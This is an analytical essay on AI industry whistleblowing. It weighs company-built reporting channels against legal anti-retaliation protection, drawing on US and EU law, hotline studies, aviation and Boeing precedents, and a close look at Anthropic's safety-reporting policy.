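# Internal AI Safety Reporting: Whether Legal Mandates, Legal Protections or Company Practice Should Come First

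## What do the two sides disagree about?

Internal AI safety reporting is how people who work at an AI company can warn someone with the power to act that a model is dangerous or that the company has broken a safety promise. An internal reporting channel is a company procedure for raising such a concern outside the normal line of management, often anonymously. An external report goes to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. People call anyone who makes either kind of report a whistleblower, but the law protects only some of them.

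Few people in the debate object to staff raising safety concerns. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a 2025 guide from the legal research institute LawAI, noted that whistleblower bills had won over even some people who usually oppose AI regulation. The two sides disagree about what should come first. The company-first view is that companies should develop reporting channels voluntarily, and lawmakers should legislate later using lessons from those channels. The protection-first view is that staff need an enforceable right against punishment before any channel can work or any company culture can change. A third position is that a single law should require both reporting channels and protection from punishment at once.

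The underlying disagreement is about what keeps staff silent. If they mostly lack a good place to take a concern, companies can provide one, and they know their own organisations better than a legislator does. If staff mostly fear the consequences of reporting, companies have a harder time helping, because the promise of protection comes from the employer they fear.

### One concern, several routes

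Suppose a tester at an AI company believes that the company released a model without finishing an evaluation that its safety framework required before release. A safety framework is the set of published rules by which a developer says it will assess and limit severe risks. No one has yet been harmed.

The tester would normally start with a manager, which is quick and may settle the matter, since another team may have run the evaluation without the tester's knowledge. But the manager may also have approved the release, and an internal reporting channel is meant for that situation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's safety framework, which allows employees to report concerns about the framework through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they choose, with protection from retaliation. The company promises that protection, but its promise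 doesn't establish how far a court would enforce it.

The board can overrule executives but depends on them for much of what it knows. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes getting round this through internal audit, a unit that checks a company's controls and reports to the board. Internal auditors could serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers and take the tester's case to the board, perhaps before a dangerous model spreads. Because auditors work for the company, the tester would worry less about confidentiality. The paper acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal auditors.

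Outside the company, a regulator may be able to investigate in ways that no colleague can, if the tester can find one with authority over the problem. LawAI considered finding the right regulator difficult enough to recommend that any federal AI whistleblower law set up a hotline or a designated office. Going to the press reaches the most people but gives the tester the least legal protection. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025), a journalist with long experience of whistleblowers writes that they usually come to the media as a last resort, after raising the concern informally, often more than once, and then trying an official channel without success.

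There is some evidence from other industries that reports do move outward in this way. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the final reports went outside. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly; the ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear. The sample is small and contains only well-known cases in which the report eventually had an effect. Concerns that managers quickly fixed would not appear on such lists, so the figures probably make internal reporting look worse than it is. However, Beri and Baker cite an earlier study without this bias towards well-known cases that found the same outward movement.

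### What the law offered before 2026

Most private employment in the United States is at will, which means the employer can end it at any time and for any reason, unless a statute, a contract or a court-made exception forbids that reason. To challenge a dismissal, a tester therefore has to find an exception that covers it.

No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report safety concerns. According to LawAI, separate federal laws cover particular industries, such as railways and food, and a broader one bans punishing employees who complain to the workplace safety agency. State courts may also treat a dismissal as unlawful if it violates a clearly established public policy, and dismissals for whistleblowing often qualify. But this rule varies by state and depends on how the court reads the facts, so even a lawyer may be unable to tell an employee in advance whether it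 applies.

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the strongest protection available to most frontier AI staff was a state law. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw as of January 2025, forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who takes information to a public authority such as a regulator or the police, to a superior, or to a colleague whose role includes investigating or fixing the problem. It also forbids retaliation against anyone the employer suspects has reported or is about to. Violators face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee, in addition to other remedies, and the court may award attorney's fees.

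So the statute covers the tester's conversation with the manager, and very likely a report through an internal channel too. It does not mention journalists. The larger difficulty is that the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, or non-compliance with a local, state or federal rule. A company's own safety framework is neither. The protection extends partially to unsafe conditions at work, which CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act* notice, displayed for staff at a California university, lists as a separate ground, but this concerns the safety of employees and not of the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, gives almost exactly the tester's case as its example: releasing a model without following the company's safety protocol may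 pose a clear risk and break no existing law.

Besides breaking its own safety framework, a company can do other dangerous things that may not be illegal. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose routine testing shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster. Before one, it is uncertain whether the conduct is illegal and whether the law protects an employee who reports it in confidence to the government. This gap between danger and illegality was also a central complaint of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that current and former AI company staff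 published in June 2024. A resourceful tester might still find a legal basis for reporting, for instance by treating a false safety claim as a misstatement to investors, but that is a lot to expect of an engineer who is deciding whether to report a concern.

LawAI contrasts California's rule with the Illinois whistleblower statute, which protects an employee who has a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The Illinois statute covers dangers as well as violations, and it requires a lower standard of belief. Good faith requires only that the employee honestly believes the report, while California's reasonable cause standard requires a belief that a reasonable person could also hold on the same facts. The difference matters for a tester who can see only half of an evaluation.

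Evaluation results and model design details may well count as trade secrets, and the California section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates trade secret confidentiality. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides a limited immunity. It shields individuals from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or an attorney. According to the U.S. Code, the disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity extends to contractors and consultants and separately covers documents filed in court under seal.

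As before, the immunity doesn't cover the tester if the release was dangerous but lawful, because there is no suspected violation to report. It never covers a disclosure to a newspaper. It also protects the tester only from a trade secrets claim, not from being fired. The Act lets a whistleblower use the secret under seal in a retaliation lawsuit, but the right to bring that lawsuit has to come from another law.

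### Three instruments that people confuse

Discussion of "whistleblower laws" often runs together three legal instruments that do different work.

A channel mandate is a duty on a company to set up and run an internal reporting channel. The best-known example is Article 8 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. It requires member states to ensure that organisations establish channels and follow-up procedures. *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, a summary in the European criminal law journal eucrim, gives the threshold for companies as fifty workers. The directive also protects the people who report, but a legislature could enact the mandate alone. A company would then have to run a channel but could still dismiss employees who used it. Article 7 reflects this difference by asking states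 to encourage internal reporting first only where the breach can be dealt with internally and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation.

Anti-retaliation protection is a legal right not to be dismissed, demoted or otherwise punished for making a report, with a remedy if that happens. It can exist without a mandate. Under Section 1102.5, a California employer with no reporting channel complies as long as it does not retaliate against employees who report. Bullock and Arnold see this as an advantage. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill they support, places no affirmative duties on companies, which they think makes it cheap to comply with and unlikely to slow innovation. But such a law does not ensure that anyone inside the company is ready to receive the tester's report.

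The third instrument is a rule that voids contracts which silence staff. Non-disclosure agreements bar employees from revealing company information, and non-disparagement agreements bar them from criticising the company. Congress has legislated on these contracts separately, without creating a hotline. The *Speak Out Act* (2022) limits their enforcement in disputes over sexual assault and sexual harassment. National Law Review's *New Speak Out Act Voids Predispute Nondisclosure and Nondisparagement Provisions* explains that this limit applies only if the employee agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. An equivalent rule for AI safety would free the tester from the fear of a contract claim but would not change the employer's power to dismiss.

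A law can also prohibit retaliation while a contract still forbids disclosure, and this combination is more relevant to AI staff than the reverse. LawAI warns that a broad non-disclosure agreement can neutralise an anti-retaliation statute that does not address contracts. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the tester has to decide whether to report before any court rules. Section 1102.5 bars any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reporting. The same words appeared in the bill that became SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and LawAI doubted that they would cover an individual agreement that was not part of a wider company policy.

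### What each order predicts

Getting the order wrong matters more in the AI industry partly because dismissed staff can lose far more than a salary. Many hold equity that vests, meaning that it becomes fully theirs only after they have stayed for a set period. Transformer reports that most OpenAI staff work at will and could forfeit lucrative future payouts if the company ended their employment. OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 also put equity that had already vested at risk. Compared with such sums, a $10,000 penalty is not much of a deterrent by itself, though a successful plaintiff may also recover other losses.

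The second is that regulators know much less than the companies do. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most of what outsiders learn about a developer's practices is what the developer chose or had to disclose. They cite a 2024 index of 14 major developers in which the average openness score was 47% on risks and 31% on the measures taken against them. This lack of information makes staff an unusually important source, which is a reason to protect them soon. It also means that legislators would be designing reporting procedures for organisations whose workings they cannot see, which is a reason to let companies experiment first.

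The three orders imply different outcomes, some of which can be tested. If the company-first view is right, we should see companies build reporting channels without a legal duty to do so and improve them over time. Staff should use these channels for serious matters, including ones that embarrass senior people, and later statutes should borrow features that have already worked somewhere. Laws written without that experience should have visible flaws, such as procedures that companies follow on paper and employees ignore.

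The protection-first view implies that voluntary channels will attract minor complaints while grave ones stay hidden or leak. It also implies that companies will change their behaviour after a protection law passes, even if the law doesn't cover internal channels. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, told Transformer that companies tend to improve their internal channels in response to whistleblower protection laws. This is plausible, because an employer who can no longer punish staff for reporting externally has a reason to want to hear their concerns first. However, the article gives no figures to support the claim, and Koch's group campaigns for such laws.

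Those who want legal mandates and legal protections adopted together should expect staff to distrust mandated reporting channels if the law doesn't protect the people who use them. They should expect protections alone to lead to lawsuits and external reports, while little would be fixed inside the company. If they are right, jurisdictions that adopted both together should do visibly better than those that adopted only one, and a long gap between the two should do lasting damage to trust.

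The timing of company policies does not clearly favour either account. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own in December 2025. Koch welcomed this as a step taken without direct pressure from regulators, but Newsom had already signed SB 53 in late September. Supporters of the company-first view can therefore count both policies as voluntary, while supporters of the protection-first view can count them as responses to pressure. Figures on how many staff use the channels and what happens to their reports would be better evidence, but at the time of the Transformer article, OpenAI had not committed to publishing any.

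## Why let companies build reporting channels before legislating?

A law requiring AI companies to set up reporting channels has to specify what the channels are for, who receives the reports and what counts as an adequate response. The main argument for letting companies go first is that nobody yet has well-tested answers to these questions.

Nobody seems to have published the full argument that companies should experiment with reporting channels before a law is written. Parts of it appear separately, usually in discussions of other safety practices. Among developers, the closest statement is probably from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He called safety frameworks a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, and said he did not want Anthropic's own framework written into law as it stood. But he was talking about how companies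 test and secure their models, which is a different problem from handling a staff complaint.

The fullest academic source for the premises of the company-first view is *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on how specific the regulation of frontier AI should be. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still at an early stage, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that regulators lack expertise and information. However, the chapter also assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and it does not conclude that lawmakers should wait. It does not discuss channels for staff concerns; the closest of the nine safety practices it examines is a structure for reporting vulnerabilities.

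### What lawmakers would have to know

In the earlier example, a tester believes that the company skipped a required evaluation. A human resources investigator could probably settle that by comparing the safety framework with the test records. But if the company ran the evaluation and the tester thinks it was too easy to reveal a dangerous capability, only a few specialists can judge the claim, and many of them either helped design the evaluation or work for a competitor. A legislator would have trouble naming the right recipient for both concerns, and might reasonably want to see what several companies tried first.

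Much of a reporting channel has nothing to do with AI, which weakens this premise. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the paper that proposed auditors as a contact for whistleblowers, distinguishes problems that need new solutions, such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, from those for which AI companies should borrow practices from other industries. Taking a report confidentially, acknowledging it, keeping it away from the person it accuses and telling the reporter what happened all seem to belong in the second group, since companies have run hotlines for decades. That leaves AI companies with narrower questions to answer: which technical concerns are serious enough for the channel, who is competent and independent enough to judge them, and how an investigator can see sensitive model information without spreading it.

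A better argument is that companies can correct mistakes faster than legislatures. If staff turn out to distrust the legal department, a company can send their reports to a board member instead within weeks. If a statute had named the legal department, the legislature would have to pass another bill. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, though they also say such rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. But a company can weaken its policy as fast as it can improve it, so an employee who reports today has to guess whether the promise of confidentiality will survive a change of management.

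An early mandate could also make a poor design the standard one. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (Dobbin, 2018), a review of a book by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes something similar after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to hold executives to account for fraud. Companies proposed new codes of ethics and regulators endorsed them, but consultants drafted them as generic guidelines with no force. The example supports the worry about settling on a bad design, but it gives much less reason to trust companies to design reporting channels, since companies commissioned the codes.

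All these premises concern the details of a channel, and a law could leave those details open. Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how they do so, urgently build up regulators' capacity, and probably move towards more specific rules over time. For reporting channels, that might mean a short statute requiring every large developer to give staff a confidential way to raise severe safety concerns with someone who did not make the disputed decision. Companies would choose the rest. This would be harder to enforce than a detailed rule, and companies would be less sure whether they complied, though Schuett and colleagues think frontier developers can cope with that uncertainty. It would also keep most of the room to experiment that supporters of the company-first view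 want. Ignorance about design therefore supports a loose mandate more than it supports letting a company have no channel at all.

To justify having no mandate, the company-first view also needs a reason to expect that companies will build good channels voluntarily.

### Does a channel pay for itself?

The usual reason is self-interest, since a company that hears about a problem early can fix it before it becomes expensive. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) provides the best evidence and was the first academic study to examine the reports themselves on a large scale. NAVEX Global, the largest provider of hotline systems, gave Stubben and Welch limited access to nearly two million reports about more than 1,000 US-listed companies. They could see what type of problem each report concerned, how much information it contained, how often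 managers opened it, how long the review took and how it ended, but they could not see the text of the reports or any names.

Stubben and Welch then compared companies by how much they used their systems. Those with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer and cheaper material lawsuits. If more reports simply meant more problems, fines and lawsuits should have risen with the number of reports. The result fits the other explanation, that all companies have problems and a busy hotline means managers hear of them.

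The effects were moderate. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the authors' figures from an earlier version of the study, covering over 900 companies. The figures are per standard deviation of use. If use followed a bell curve, one standard deviation would be the difference between an average company and one that uses its channel more than about five in six other companies do.

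| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The paper also found no evidence that companies with busier internal channels had more reports to regulators. That should reassure executives who fear that a hotline will lead staff to complain to the government.

These are correlations, and well-run companies may both promote their hotlines and get into less trouble, without the promotion preventing the trouble. According to the 2018 summary, more profitable companies used their systems more, while companies with weaker governance or more signs of managed earnings in their accounts used them less. Stubben and Welch controlled for related variables, but nobody can measure everything that makes a company well run. They reasoned that one bias could be ruled out,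 because if the severity of a company's problems drove both reports and lawsuits, the two would rise together, and they moved in opposite directions.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence on what should come first, because Sarbanes-Oxley has required listed companies in the United States to have an internal channel since 2002. Stubben and Welch could only compare companies that used a compulsory channel a lot with companies that used one a little. Their results suggest that an active channel may be worth having, but cannot show that companies would have built one voluntarily. If anything, the variation in use suggests that many companies did not see the benefit even after paying for the system.

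They list reasons why managers might hold back. Anonymous reports could replace conversations with managers and damage the company's culture. Employees who expect to lose their jobs could file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection. The system also leaves a digital record that a court could order the company to hand over. This last worry is probably stronger at an AI company. If a tester warned two weeks before release that a model was unsafe, that message would be very damaging evidence after a disaster.

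Only 0.7% of the reports raised accounting and financial concerns, the subject Congress had in mind when it required the channels. Human resources problems such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9%, business integrity concerns such as bribery and conflicts of interest 15.7%, misuse of company assets 11.8%, and workplace safety 8.1%.

The narrow mandate did little harm, although someone who favours waiting can cite the 0.7% figure as evidence that legislators predict badly what staff will report. Companies widened the channels themselves, and 0.7% of nearly two million reports is still more than ten thousand about accounting. At an AI company, reports about severe model risks would probably also be a very small share of the total, and one that sent everything to human resources by default could easily mishandle the few that mattered most.

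A company also has the strongest financial reason to act on internal reports when it would bear the losses. Harassment claims and workplace injuries lead to lawsuits that a company can expect within a few years, so early warning saves it money. If a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, the harm might never happen and would fall mostly on outsiders, while delaying the release has an immediate cost. Schuett and colleagues assume this mismatch of incentives. A company following its commercial interests might therefore run an excellent channel for harassment complaints and a weak one for the concerns that matter most to the public.

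### What would make it an experiment?

Company-first supporters often speak as if differences between companies were already evidence. They become evidence only under fairly demanding conditions.

For a comparison to be useful, companies' reporting channels would have to differ in ways that matter, and the companies would have to know how they differ. One might send technical concerns to a board member, another to an outside law firm, and a third to a panel of its own researchers. If they all buy the same hotline from the same vendor and copy each other's policy, there is nothing to compare. It would also help if each company changed one feature at a time and recorded when, so that it could compare its own figures before and after.

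They would also have to measure whether the channels work. The number of reports is a poor guide, because a company with none may be safe or may have staff who are afraid to report. Better measures would include how long investigations take, how often they confirm the concern, what the company changed as a result, and how each reporter's pay and career changed over the next year or two. Anonymous surveys could measure how many staff had seen something serious and kept quiet, which can't be learned from a hotline log. When a concern later becomes public, an outsider could check whether anyone had first raised it inside the company.

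The companies would then have to publish the results in a comparable form. They may be reluctant to, because readers may take a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company. Stubben and Welch's finding suggests that this reading is often wrong, but a company may still not want to publish first. A shared template would reduce the problem, since every company would publish the same types of figures at the same time. Without publication, neither lawmakers nor other companies can learn from a company's mistakes.

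Finally, some body has to collect the results, with the authority to turn them into rules and a deadline for doing so. Supporters of waiting leave out this condition most easily. Unless someone is responsible for deciding when to legislate, a company can always argue, usually correctly, that another year of experience would be useful.

Even with all of this in place, the AI industry would produce case studies at best, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and severe safety concerns should be rare. Stubben and Welch had data on over 1,000 companies and still could not establish cause and effect. Case studies can still be useful. One well-documented case in which a report reached the board and stopped a release would help lawmakers decide who should receive reports. However, statistics from the industry are unlikely to show which design is best, so a legislature that waits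 for such proof could wait indefinitely.

Letting companies experiment with reporting channels before legislation also puts employees at risk. If a channel fails, the company loses some information, but the employee who trusted it may lose a job. The results may also be misleading, because staff who expect punishment will not use even a well-designed channel, and an observer could easily blame the design for its low use.

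### How aviation did it

US aviation is the best precedent for learning from voluntary programmes before making channels compulsory, because it comes closest of any industry to meeting the conditions above. But companies did not act alone at the start, and employees had legal protection well before channels became compulsory.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving and processing the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents are not covered. Pilots made these reports to an outside agency, and the government offered them protection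 from its own penalties from early on.

Airlines developed their own reporting programmes in the 1990s. American Airlines began one for its pilots in 1994, and the FAA issued general guidance on Aviation Safety Action Programs in 1997. The airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union sign an agreement to set up each programme. A pilot or mechanic reports a mistake or hazard, and a committee with a representative from each party decides by consensus how to respond. Because the aim is to fix the problem, the FAA normally forgoes legal penalties for reports the committee accepts, unless the conduct was deliberate or criminal. Airlines choose whether to take part, but they share control of the process with the regulator and, usually, the union.

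The next step was the safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding hazards, assessing the risks and checking that the remedies work. The FAA published guidance on these systems in 2006 and began a voluntary pilot project in 2007. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. Congress responded in August 2010 with a law that ordered the FAA to make airlines adopt safety management systems, and told it to consider including the existing safety action programmes in them.

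The FAA published the final rule in January 2015, more than two years after Congress's deadline, and gave airlines until January 2018 to comply. The rule requires each airline to have a confidential system through which employees can report hazards, incidents and concerns and suggest improvements. The safety action programmes themselves stayed voluntary. The FAA thus required reporting systems but left airlines some choice about their form, much as Schuett and colleagues would recommend for AI.

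This roughly matches the company-first sequence, but aviation had features that the AI industry lacks. Airlines volunteered for programmes that the regulator had helped to design. FAA staff sat on the committees and saw individual cases, so the agency did not depend on what companies chose to publish. Congress eventually instructed the agency to act by a set date. The process was also slow, with the 2015 rule coming nearly nine years after the 2006 guidance and over twenty years after American's first programme. It took a fatal crash to move Congress from encouragement to a mandate, which is not a reassuring model for a technology whose worst accidents might be much larger.

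The history of legal protection in aviation does not fully support either side. In April 2000, Congress passed a law, known as AIR21, that forbids airlines and their contractors to punish employees for reporting violations of federal aviation safety rules to their employer or the government. Airline staff therefore had a federal right against retaliation for almost fifteen years before the channel mandate, which counts against using aviation as an example of voluntary channels succeeding without protection. But the first airline programmes came before AIR21, and pilots who used them relied on the regulator's promise not to penalise them, the terms of the agreements and strong unions. A supporter of the company-first view can fairly say that negotiated protection was enough to get reporting started, although most AI staff have no union and no equivalent agreement.

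The reports themselves also differ. The airline programmes were designed largely for employees who had made a mistake themselves or noticed an operational hazard. A pilot who admits a mistake needs forgiveness, which a regulator and an airline can agree to provide. The AI tester in the earlier example has done nothing wrong, but is accusing managers of a bad decision, and those managers influence the tester's pay and career. A channel that works well for people admitting their own mistakes might therefore work badly for the tester.

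Boeing is a closer comparison. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that ordered the FAA to require safety management systems at aircraft manufacturers. It also expressly extended the protection against retaliation to manufacturers' employees. The FAA issued its rule in April 2024, covering charter and air tour operators as well as companies that hold both the design and the production approval for the same aircraft, engine or propeller. Manufacturers' employees therefore had express protection for over three years before the FAA issued the mandate.

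In the meantime Boeing had a safety management system under the FAA's voluntary programme, and an internal reporting system called Speak Up. The 2020 law also created an independent expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture, which reported in February 2024, two months before the new rule. The panel found a disconnect between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Employees were confused about which reporting system to use and when, and some questioned whether the systems would protect them from retaliation. A reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the Boeing employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, but the panel thought that retaliation against them was still possible, particularly through salary decisions and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

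Boeing's voluntary period produced evidence, but an outside panel with a mandate from Congress had to find it. Boeing's written procedures largely followed the accepted model, so a lawmaker who had read only those might have copied them. The case also counts against the protection-first view, since staff still had doubts after the legal right had existed for three years. It is hard to say how much it counts, because the right was new and Boeing's safety culture problems predated it.

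### When the courts copy the companies

The most serious objection to letting companies go first is that lawmakers may eventually copy what they build, which gives companies some influence over the standard they will later be held to. This has happened in employment discrimination law.

*The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), by the sociologists Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, argues that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it regulates, whereas most accounts treat law as something external to which organisations respond. The paper calls this endogeneity. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in broad terms and did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. Personnel professionals promoted internal grievance procedures, modelled on the public courts, as a sensible way to comply, and employers adopted them, partly to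 show that they were complying. Courts then began to treat the procedures as evidence of fairness, which gave them a legal value they had lacked when employers first adopted them.

According to Dobbin, judges at first mentioned grievance procedures in an occasional decision, then treated them as relevant but not enough to clear the employer. In two 1998 decisions, the Supreme Court accepted them as part of a defence in harassment cases. An employer can use the defence if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. The defence is unavailable if a supervisor's harassment ended in a dismissal, demotion or similar action. Even with that exception, if employees chose not to trust the company's channel, the company could now use that choice against them in court.

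Later work tested whether judges look at how well the procedures function. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies had become symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and then in the courts. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers did much better when judges saw that such structures existed and, without examining them, inferred that there had been no discrimination. This statistical association can't fully separate the judges' reasoning from the strength of each case, but it is what one would expect if having the procedure mattered more than how it worked.

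Dobbin also reports that the federal agency that handles discrimination claims received about 80,000 complaints a year when he wrote. Only a small fraction of the people who complained got any benefit, and nearly half alleged that their employers had retaliated against them.

The same could happen in AI. Large developers could adopt similar hotlines, a later statute could require a "reasonable" channel, and courts could decide that reasonable means what those developers already have. An employee who went to a regulator after hearing from colleagues that the hotline was useless would then have to explain why they hadn't used it. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because judges don't know how to run a reporting system and it is convenient for them to defer to established industry practice.

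This history also suggests a less flattering reading of Stubben and Welch's results. Dobbin says plaintiffs' lawyers advise clients to drop discrimination cases when the employer can point to a programme, even an empty one. Some of the fall in lawsuits at companies with busy hotlines might therefore come from a stronger legal defence rather than fewer problems. This can't be the whole explanation, because the companies in the study all had channels and differed in how much staff used them, and government fines fell too. But lawsuits are an imperfect measure of how much harm a company does.

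The best reply for the company-first side is that the history of employment discrimination law began with a vague statute rather than with company practice. The statute already banned retaliation against people who complained, but it left employers to work out the rest and judges to approve it case by case. Passing a law before anyone knew what a good procedure looked like was part of the problem. According to Dobbin, Edelman asks whether the country might have been better off if the 1964 Act had failed and activists had gone on to win a stronger one. He also cites the sociologist Anthony Chen, who thinks activists might have done better to wait until Congress could create an agency with the power to set standards for employers. In the 1970s, the government did something similar for companies with federal contracts, setting standards and enforcing them, until the Reagan administration dismantled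 the system.

That reply is speculative, since nobody knows whether a better Act would have passed, and the people who would have waited for it were suffering discrimination in the meantime. It also supports a particular kind of waiting, in which an agency studies what companies do, sets a standard based on results and checks whether companies meet it. In aviation, the FAA did much of this work from inside the programmes. The loose mandate that Schuett and colleagues' approach suggests would be vulnerable to the same process as the Act if passed on its own, which is presumably one reason they pair principles with close oversight. A legislature that wanted to let AI companies go first could appoint the agency now and require companies to give it their results, while letting them design their own reporting channels.

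## What have AI companies built, and what can lawmakers learn from it?

Anthropic's channel for reporting safety concerns is probably the best documented of those that AI companies have built. It grew out of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary safety framework. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised staff a way to report that the company was not following its own rules. By 2024 they could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic also promised to protect reporters from retaliation, investigate their reports, and escalate any about the officer's own conduct to at least one board member.

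Anthropic first published the detailed terms in December 2025, as a separate policy. It released a revision internally in February 2026 and later published that too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's report card on AI companies, lists a version dated 24 March, which may be when Anthropic posted the revision or edited it again.

### How Anthropic's channel works

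Anthropic wrote its whistleblowing policy for employees and board members. In its first reading of the policy, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Karl Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative said that research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models also appeared able to use the reporting channel, but it wanted to confirm how far this went. Anthropic later told the Future of Life Institute that its protection against retaliation extends to former employees, contractors, suppliers with access to its systems and people who help a whistleblower. Including outside testers makes sense because they may be the only people besides staff who examine a model before its release.

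The policy covers suspected noncompliance with the RSP. A tester can use it to report a belief that Anthropic skipped an evaluation the RSP requires, but not a belief that the RSP requires too little. Fraud, harassment and other violations of law fall under separate policies that Anthropic has not published. Anthropic told the Institute that one of these is a general whistleblowing policy covering violations of law, company policies and company standards.

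Staff who want to stay anonymous report through NAVEX, the hotline provider whose records Stubben and Welch studied. The Institute gave Anthropic full marks for anonymous two-way communication, which lets investigators question a reporter without learning who it is. This is valuable for technical complaints, where an investigator may need to know which test run or model version the reporter means.

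Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The company told the Institute that the people who handle reports include dedicated AI experts, and that they can open an investigation and hire outside specialists without management's approval. The board receives quarterly updates. Reports about the officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She has a seat on the board, which fits the 2024 promise, but she is also a founder of the company and the chief executive's sister.

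That exception may apply more often than it first seems. Under the 2024 version of the RSP, the chief executive and the officer decided together whether a model was safe enough to release. If a tester thinks the company released a model without a required evaluation, the officer probably approved the decision the tester is complaining about. The tester has to notice this and choose the other route, which leads to a colleague of the two people who made the decision. The Institute gave Anthropic 5 out of 10 on whether complaints go to an impartial recipient and zero on whether there is a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

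The February revision added a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. A tester can ask whether something would break the RSP without formally alleging that something has. This probably brings in concerns that people would otherwise keep to themselves, since a tester who is unsure whether another team ran the evaluation can check before accusing anyone. But a conversation may leave no record. If the tester is later dismissed and has to show that the concern was the reason, a dated formal report is much better evidence, so anyone who expects trouble has good reason to put even an informal question in writing.

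It is also unclear how far the law backs the policy's promise against retaliation. Anthropic states in the policy that it considers internal reports of RSP noncompliance legally protected. AIWI noted that this protection could have several legal bases and wanted to know which one Anthropic meant. The basis matters because Anthropic could breach the RSP without breaking any law, so California's general whistleblower statute may not cover the tester's report.

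There is also a gap between the RSP and the framework Anthropic uses to comply with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and describes it, on a transparency page updated in July 2026, as its compliance framework for SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, but the RSP currently sets no thresholds for any of these risks. On the same page, Anthropic describes the anonymous channel as specifically for violations of commitments under the RSP. If the skipped evaluation concerned cyberattacks, it is therefore doubtful that the published policy would cover the tester's report. The unpublished general policy probably would, but an outsider can't check its terms.

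Anthropic can also change what counts as a violation. In February 2026 it weakened its earlier commitment to pause development, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Once a company removes a commitment, nobody can report a breach of it. Staff who thought the change itself was dangerous could not have reported it as noncompliance, but they could have raised it in Anthropic's general forum for safety concerns, which is separate from the anonymous channel.

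### What the other developers have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026 and based on evidence collected up to 3 June, is the most recent comparison of the industry. The Institute's researchers rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, which they took mainly from an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's Whistleblower Directive. The items fall into five groups: how people can report, how the company protects them, how it investigates, how it checks that the system works, and whether its policy covers AI safety in particular. The overall score equals the average of the five group scores. The researchers gave a zero to any item they had no information on.

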